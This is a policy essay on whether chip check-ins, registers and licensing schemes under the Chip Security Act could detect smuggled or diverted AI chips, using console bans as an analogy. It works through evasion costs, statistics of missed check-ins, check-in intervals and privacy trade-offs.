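Foster's operating licences and the location checks in the Chip Security Act both assume that an AI chip, or its owner, will keep answering to someone outside the data centre. Console makers have relied on something similar for about twenty years. Applied to chips, their experience suggests this argument:

1. People who break a device's rules eventually connect it again.
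2. The connection shows the authority that something is wrong.
3. The authority can do something about it.

If so, a regulator wouldn't need to watch every chip, because offenders would expose themselves. But all three steps have to hold for the same device. If each held for half of all offenders, independently of the others, the regulator would catch and stop only one in eight.

Published work on AI chips mostly uses other precedents. Ansari compares chip verification with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel's paid processor features. The comparison with console bans does not come from those papers, and nobody seems to have tested it on chips. The chip fleets in the examples are invented.

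A console pirate has to alter the console or imitate a game card, but a smuggler can break an export rule by shipping a genuine chip to the wrong country. A regulator therefore has to look for diverted chips (those in a place or with an owner that the rules forbid) as well as modified ones.

### Whether a data centre needs to reconnect

A Switch owner reconnects because Nintendo runs the online services he wants, but a data centre does its valuable work inside the building. Training a model requires chips, electricity, data and a fast network between the chips, but nothing from Nvidia's servers during the run. Staff can bring in software on a disk. Some legitimate data centres already work without an outside connection, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act's option of on-site audits protects them.

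The best counterargument is that large data centres depend on outside help. Operators want new firmware to fix faults, and a chip maker could release each update only to chips that had checked in. But a company that needs its chips for one long training run can probably manage without updates for a few months.

Repairs give the maker a better chance of detecting smuggled chips, because it can identify a returned chip by its serial number. But the owner of smuggled chips can throw the broken ones away. If he has 10,000 chips and 5% fail in a year, he still has 9,500. He also has to install the cluster without the maker's engineers, which may delay him more than the broken chips do.

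A cloud provider has a much stronger need for a connection, because its customers reach the chips over the internet. But the provider controls the network equipment, so it can let customers in while blocking messages to the authority's server. A Switch owner can't as easily play online while blocking Nintendo, because the game's servers require a token that only Nintendo issues. Cloud customers could partly recreate that dependence by requiring attestation before they send data to a chip. Ansari notes that cloud companies already use attestation commercially to protect customers who share hardware. A laboratory that trains its own models on its own chips has no such customers to require attestation.

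Smugglers have even less reason to stay in contact with the manufacturer. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described how a shell company in a third country buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, while others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Neither the smugglers nor their customers are likely to make warranty claims.

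Nvidia can offer its customers the chance to buy next year's chips, an incentive that console makers can't match. A cloud company that wants those chips has good reason to keep Fleet Intelligence running. O'Gara and colleagues add a second possible incentive, which is that governments might not need to extend export controls to more countries if they could reliably tell where chips had gone. Both incentives work on companies that have a reputation to protect and expect to keep buying from Nvidia. As with console bans, the people who stay offline are disproportionately those with the least to lose by it, and with chips they are also the people a regulator most wants to find.

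AI chips have been smuggled on a large scale while no general rule required them to check in. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. In October 2026 the company was still calling the known diversion insignificant, according to Infobae. On 3 December Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). These events don't show whether check-ins work, because most of the smuggled chips never had to make one, but they do suggest that a maker either learns little about its chips after selling them or is reluctant to discuss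 what it learns.

### What a check-in would reveal

If a diverted or modified chip does connect, the authority can examine its signed reply, its firmware fingerprint and the time it took to answer. The operator has to get all of these right for every chip without seeing the records the authority checks them against. On a 14-day schedule, an operator hiding 10,000 chips would have to send about 260,000 convincing replies a year. Microsoft had a similar advantage over the developers of altered Xbox 360 drive firmware.

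Someone trying to defeat the controls on AI chips may be much richer than a console pirate. Microsoft aimed to make an attack on the Xbox One cost about $600. If an AI chip costs $30,000, a fleet of 10,000 is worth $300 million, and an owner who spends 1% of that on defeating the controls has a budget of $3 million. A state also needs a method that works in only one building and can keep it secret, whereas a pirate's method usually has to work in thousands of homes and be published before others can use it.

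Ansari assesses commercial companies, well-funded non-state groups and governments separately for this reason. The paper argues that chips don't have to be impossible to break as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is closer to how nuclear inspectors work. It also cites Intel's SGX, an isolated environment on ordinary processors, as a warning because researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in it.

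The key that identifies a chip is an obvious target. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access might extract it. They propose identifying chips by fingerprints of the hardware itself, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but a national register might hold a million chips, and some owners might try to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

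A truthful check-in can also miss a violation. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to chips. The department argued that companies could otherwise get round the restrictions by using computing services from data centres in third countries, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Suppose a provider in Malaysia rents chips to a customer who isn't allowed to buy them. The chips are genuine, run approved firmware and are where they should be. Their reports would not reveal the problem, though the provider's customer records might.

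Sometimes the evidence comes from outside the check-in system. Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* describes a method, published by the researcher Will Depue in November 2026, for telling which kind of chip a developer used to start a model. Before training, a computer fills the model with pseudorandom numbers, and the chip's design affects how it arranges them. Traces can survive training. Depue exactly reproduced 445 rows of these numbers from a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on one of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, but not on an older H100. He found signs of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware.

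Denuvo also learned of cracks from what the crackers published. Depue's method needs the finished model's weights, so it doesn't work on models that a company keeps private. It identifies the type of chip, not the particular chip or its location, so a match doesn't rule out that the developer rented the hardware abroad. Now that the method is public, a careful developer could generate the starting weights on a different machine.

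### Acting against a chip in another country

Microsoft could ban consoles easily because it ran the service it was cutting off. It didn't need a court order or the console's address. An American regulator that learns a chip is in Shenzhen has no comparable service to withdraw. It could ask China to seize the chip, but China may want the chip there.

Offline licensing would change this if the chip's lock still worked. Ansari describes one version, from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ten thousand such chips would do the work of 100 unrestricted ones, so a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years. No console ban is that severe. But the Chip Security Act doesn't require such a lock, and foreign governments may refuse to accept one.

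China's objections began before any such law. On 31 July 2025 its cybersecurity regulator said it had met Nvidia about the H20 chip, and that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's chips (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies the accusation, but buyers who believe the accusation have good reason to keep the chips off the internet. Giving the authority more power over connected chips could therefore lead buyers to connect fewer of them.

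Acting against the company that bought the chips is more practical. Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia said it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. The penalty affects only future purchases, not the chips Megaspeed already has. It would also do little to deter a shell company that plans to disappear anyway.

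A buyer can also hide behind other organisations. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found restricted chips reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Huang told the Senate in a written statement that no company can stop smuggling alone.

A chip regulator has a big advantage over a console maker. Microsoft couldn't inspect 20 million living rooms, but a large AI cluster fills a building and uses a lot of electricity. Ansari notes that power records and infrared images can help find an undeclared data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could also use location data from check-ins to focus investigations and find missing chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. Console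 bans arguably meet that standard, because an owner who wanted both copied games and online play had to buy a second console.

### Why silence means more from a registered chip

The comparison with consoles is least helpful when a device stays offline. Nobody has to connect an Xbox 360, so Microsoft can't conclude anything when one doesn't connect. A regulator could keep a register of AI chips, require each to check in by a certain date, and question the owner of any chip that missed its date, even if the chip had never sent a suspicious message.

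IAPS recommends combining timed location checks with a central chip register, and Ansari compares such a register to the records nuclear authorities keep of fissile material. The register would need to track each chip through every resale. Huang told the Senate that smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer". If the register listed only the original buyer, that company could say it had sold the chips and knew nothing more.

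If a register lists 10,000 chips and 2% of them miss any given check-in for innocent reasons, such as a fault or a move between buildings, the authority would expect about 200 chips to miss each one. If someone diverts 1,000 chips and keeps them offline, about 180 of the other 9,000 will still miss the check-in, bringing the total to about 1,180, almost six times the usual number.

| Registered chips | Diverted and silent | Innocent and silent | Total silent | Share of silent chips diverted |
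|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 1,180 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 19,980 | 20,980 | 4.8% |

In the register of a million chips, the same diversion raises the total by less than 5%. On paper, this is still noticeable. If every chip missed its check-in independently, the usual chance variation (the standard deviation) would be

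√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140 chips

An increase of 980 is seven times that, so chance would be a very poor explanation.

But chips don't miss their check-ins independently. If a data centre with 50,000 chips loses its connection on the day they are due, about 49,000 more chips than usual miss their check-ins. A fault in the authority's own server could stop every chip on the register from checking in, as Microsoft's network change cut off every Xbox Live user in 2013. A much smaller disturbance would also hide the diversion. If a holiday or a bad firmware update raises the rate of innocent missed check-ins from 2% to 2.1%, another 1,000 chips miss theirs, about as many as the smuggler took.

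Stored chips could distort the total even more. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Chips in storage can't respond to check-ins. If a register counted them as silent, that one stockpile would be thirty times the 20,000 chips in the example that are silent for innocent reasons. The authority would need a separate category for stored chips, and someone would have to check that they were there.

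Comparing the number of silent chips at each owner works better than watching the total. Suppose the million chips belong to 500 companies with 2,000 each, so each company normally has about 40 silent chips. If one company diverts 1,000, it will have about 1,020 silent chips, which is easy to notice. If a smuggler instead took two chips from each company, each count would rise only from 40 to 42, which is probably too small a change to notice. But collecting 1,000 chips that way would be very difficult, and the shell-company trade that Grunewald describes is much more concentrated.

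The authority can also wait for a second missed check-in. If an honest chip's misses were independent of each other, only about 400 of the 999,000 honest chips would miss two in a row, compared with all 1,000 diverted ones. In practice, a broken chip stays broken, so more honest chips would miss both.

This arithmetic can't show why a particular chip is silent, so someone has to visit the site. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now but warns that it is labour-intensive. Inspectors can save effort by checking a random sample. If half of a site's 2,000 registered chips are missing, an inspector who picks ten serial numbers at random has only about one chance in a thousand of finding all ten present. If only 20 are missing, the inspector would have to check nearly 300 to have a 95% chance of discovering that any are missing.

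An inspector also has to confirm that the hardware is real. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* says that companies can pass audits by showing inspectors replica servers that don't work, while the real chips are elsewhere. The inspector could counter this by choosing some chips, having staff switch them on, and sending each a new challenge to sign.

Advance notice also weakens an audit, since an owner who knows the date can borrow chips or move them back for the day. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March 2026 version of the bill refers to "periodic" on-site audits and doesn't require surprise visits, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

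The reporting duty may fall on the wrong party. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the 2025 version of the bill as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. An American exporter has to obey that rule, but a foreign owner who buys the chip three sales later may be beyond the reach of American law. That owner would have to answer the regulator's questions about a chip that has stopped checking in only if a contract or their own government required it.

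### How the interval affects a 90-day training run

A check-in deadline also has to be short compared with the activity it is meant to catch. Suppose a company takes its chips offline just after a successful check-in to hide a forbidden 90-day training run. If the next check-in is due more than 90 days later, the company can finish the run before missing it.

If the chips must check in every 14 days, they miss their first check-in on day 14 of the 90-day run. If the authority then needs 60 days to arrange an inspection, its staff arrive on day 74 and can stop the run. A 30-day grace period would delay them until day 104, two weeks after the run had finished.

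With a 180-day interval, the company can start the 90-day run just after a check-in, finish it, reconnect the chips and check in again with 90 days to spare. If it started at a random time, there would be a 50% chance of a deadline falling during the run, but it can choose when to start. Similarly, if the chip stops when its licence expires, a fresh 180-day licence would cover the whole run, while a 14-day licence would interrupt it if the lock worked.

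The long interval between reports doesn't necessarily destroy the evidence. If the chip's meter is intact, its next report could show three months of heavy use, much as a console might store a record of offline piracy until it reconnects. The authority could then punish the company, but the company would already have the model.

Shorter check-in intervals create more work for compliant chip owners and the authority. A million chips would make about 26 million check-ins a year at 14-day intervals, compared with two million at 180-day intervals. If 2% of check-ins failed for innocent reasons, the authority would have about 520,000 failures a year to deal with instead of 40,000. It could ignore most isolated failures, but then it would react more slowly to real diversion.

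### What a minimal check-in gives away

A check-in can be as small as a signed reply with the chip's identity and firmware fingerprint. It needn't contain any of the owner's data, the model or a description of the work, so it doesn't have to let a government inspect what a company is training.

The authority still learns things that the message doesn't state, such as when the chip was switched on and connected. The internet address may identify the operator, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that location checks can show when someone is using a chip as well as where it is. A register that follows resales also records who owns each chip.

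These details reveal more in combination. Suppose 8,000 chips that used to check in from three sites all start checking in from one new address in the same week. The authority could reasonably guess that the company is assembling a large cluster, perhaps months before it announces a new model. A rival would pay for that information, and an employee might leak it. O'Gara and colleagues raise concerns about trade secrets and surveillance, and call for rules on how outsiders can access and use the data the mechanisms report.

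| Form of check-in | What the message contains | What the recipient can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence request by email every 180 days | Chip numbers and the owner's application | Who plans to use the chips |
| Signed reply to a challenge every 14 days | Identity and firmware fingerprint | Rough location, operator and whether the chip was on |
| Continuous monitoring | Operating data such as temperature and use | When the owner runs large jobs, and how heavily |

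Critics can fairly object that even a minimal check-in is a form of reporting. CNAS said its licensing plan needed no secret monitoring of users, but a scheme can meet that standard and still reveal to someone outside the data centre which chips are active. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to build official access into encrypted communications. The comparison goes too far for a minimal check-in, because the Clipper Chip was designed to let officials read what people sent. It is fairer as a warning about compulsory features that owners can't remove and that might contain flaws.

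Supporters can answer that a signed reply every two weeks reveals far less than continuous monitoring. It also matters who receives the information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that under the Chip Security Act companies, not the government, would prove where chips are. That may reassure an American cloud provider more than a Chinese one, since the US government could still audit the company's records.

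This reply justifies collecting less, but it doesn't make the objection wrong. A supporter who promises "no reporting" and then requires a signal every two weeks will lose the trust of the owners whose cooperation the scheme needs. It would be more accurate to promise no reporting of the workload and to publish exactly which fields the chip sends.

Designers could reduce what a check-in reveals, but some ways of doing so would weaken the scheme. They could let each chip reply at a random time within its 14-day window, which would make it harder to tell when a company starts large jobs, with little disadvantage to the authority. They could also let an owner report only a total, such as 9,800 of 10,000 chips present, if the authority could verify it. This would hide the movements of individual chips, but an inspector sent to investigate the other 200 wouldn't know which serial numbers to ask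 for.
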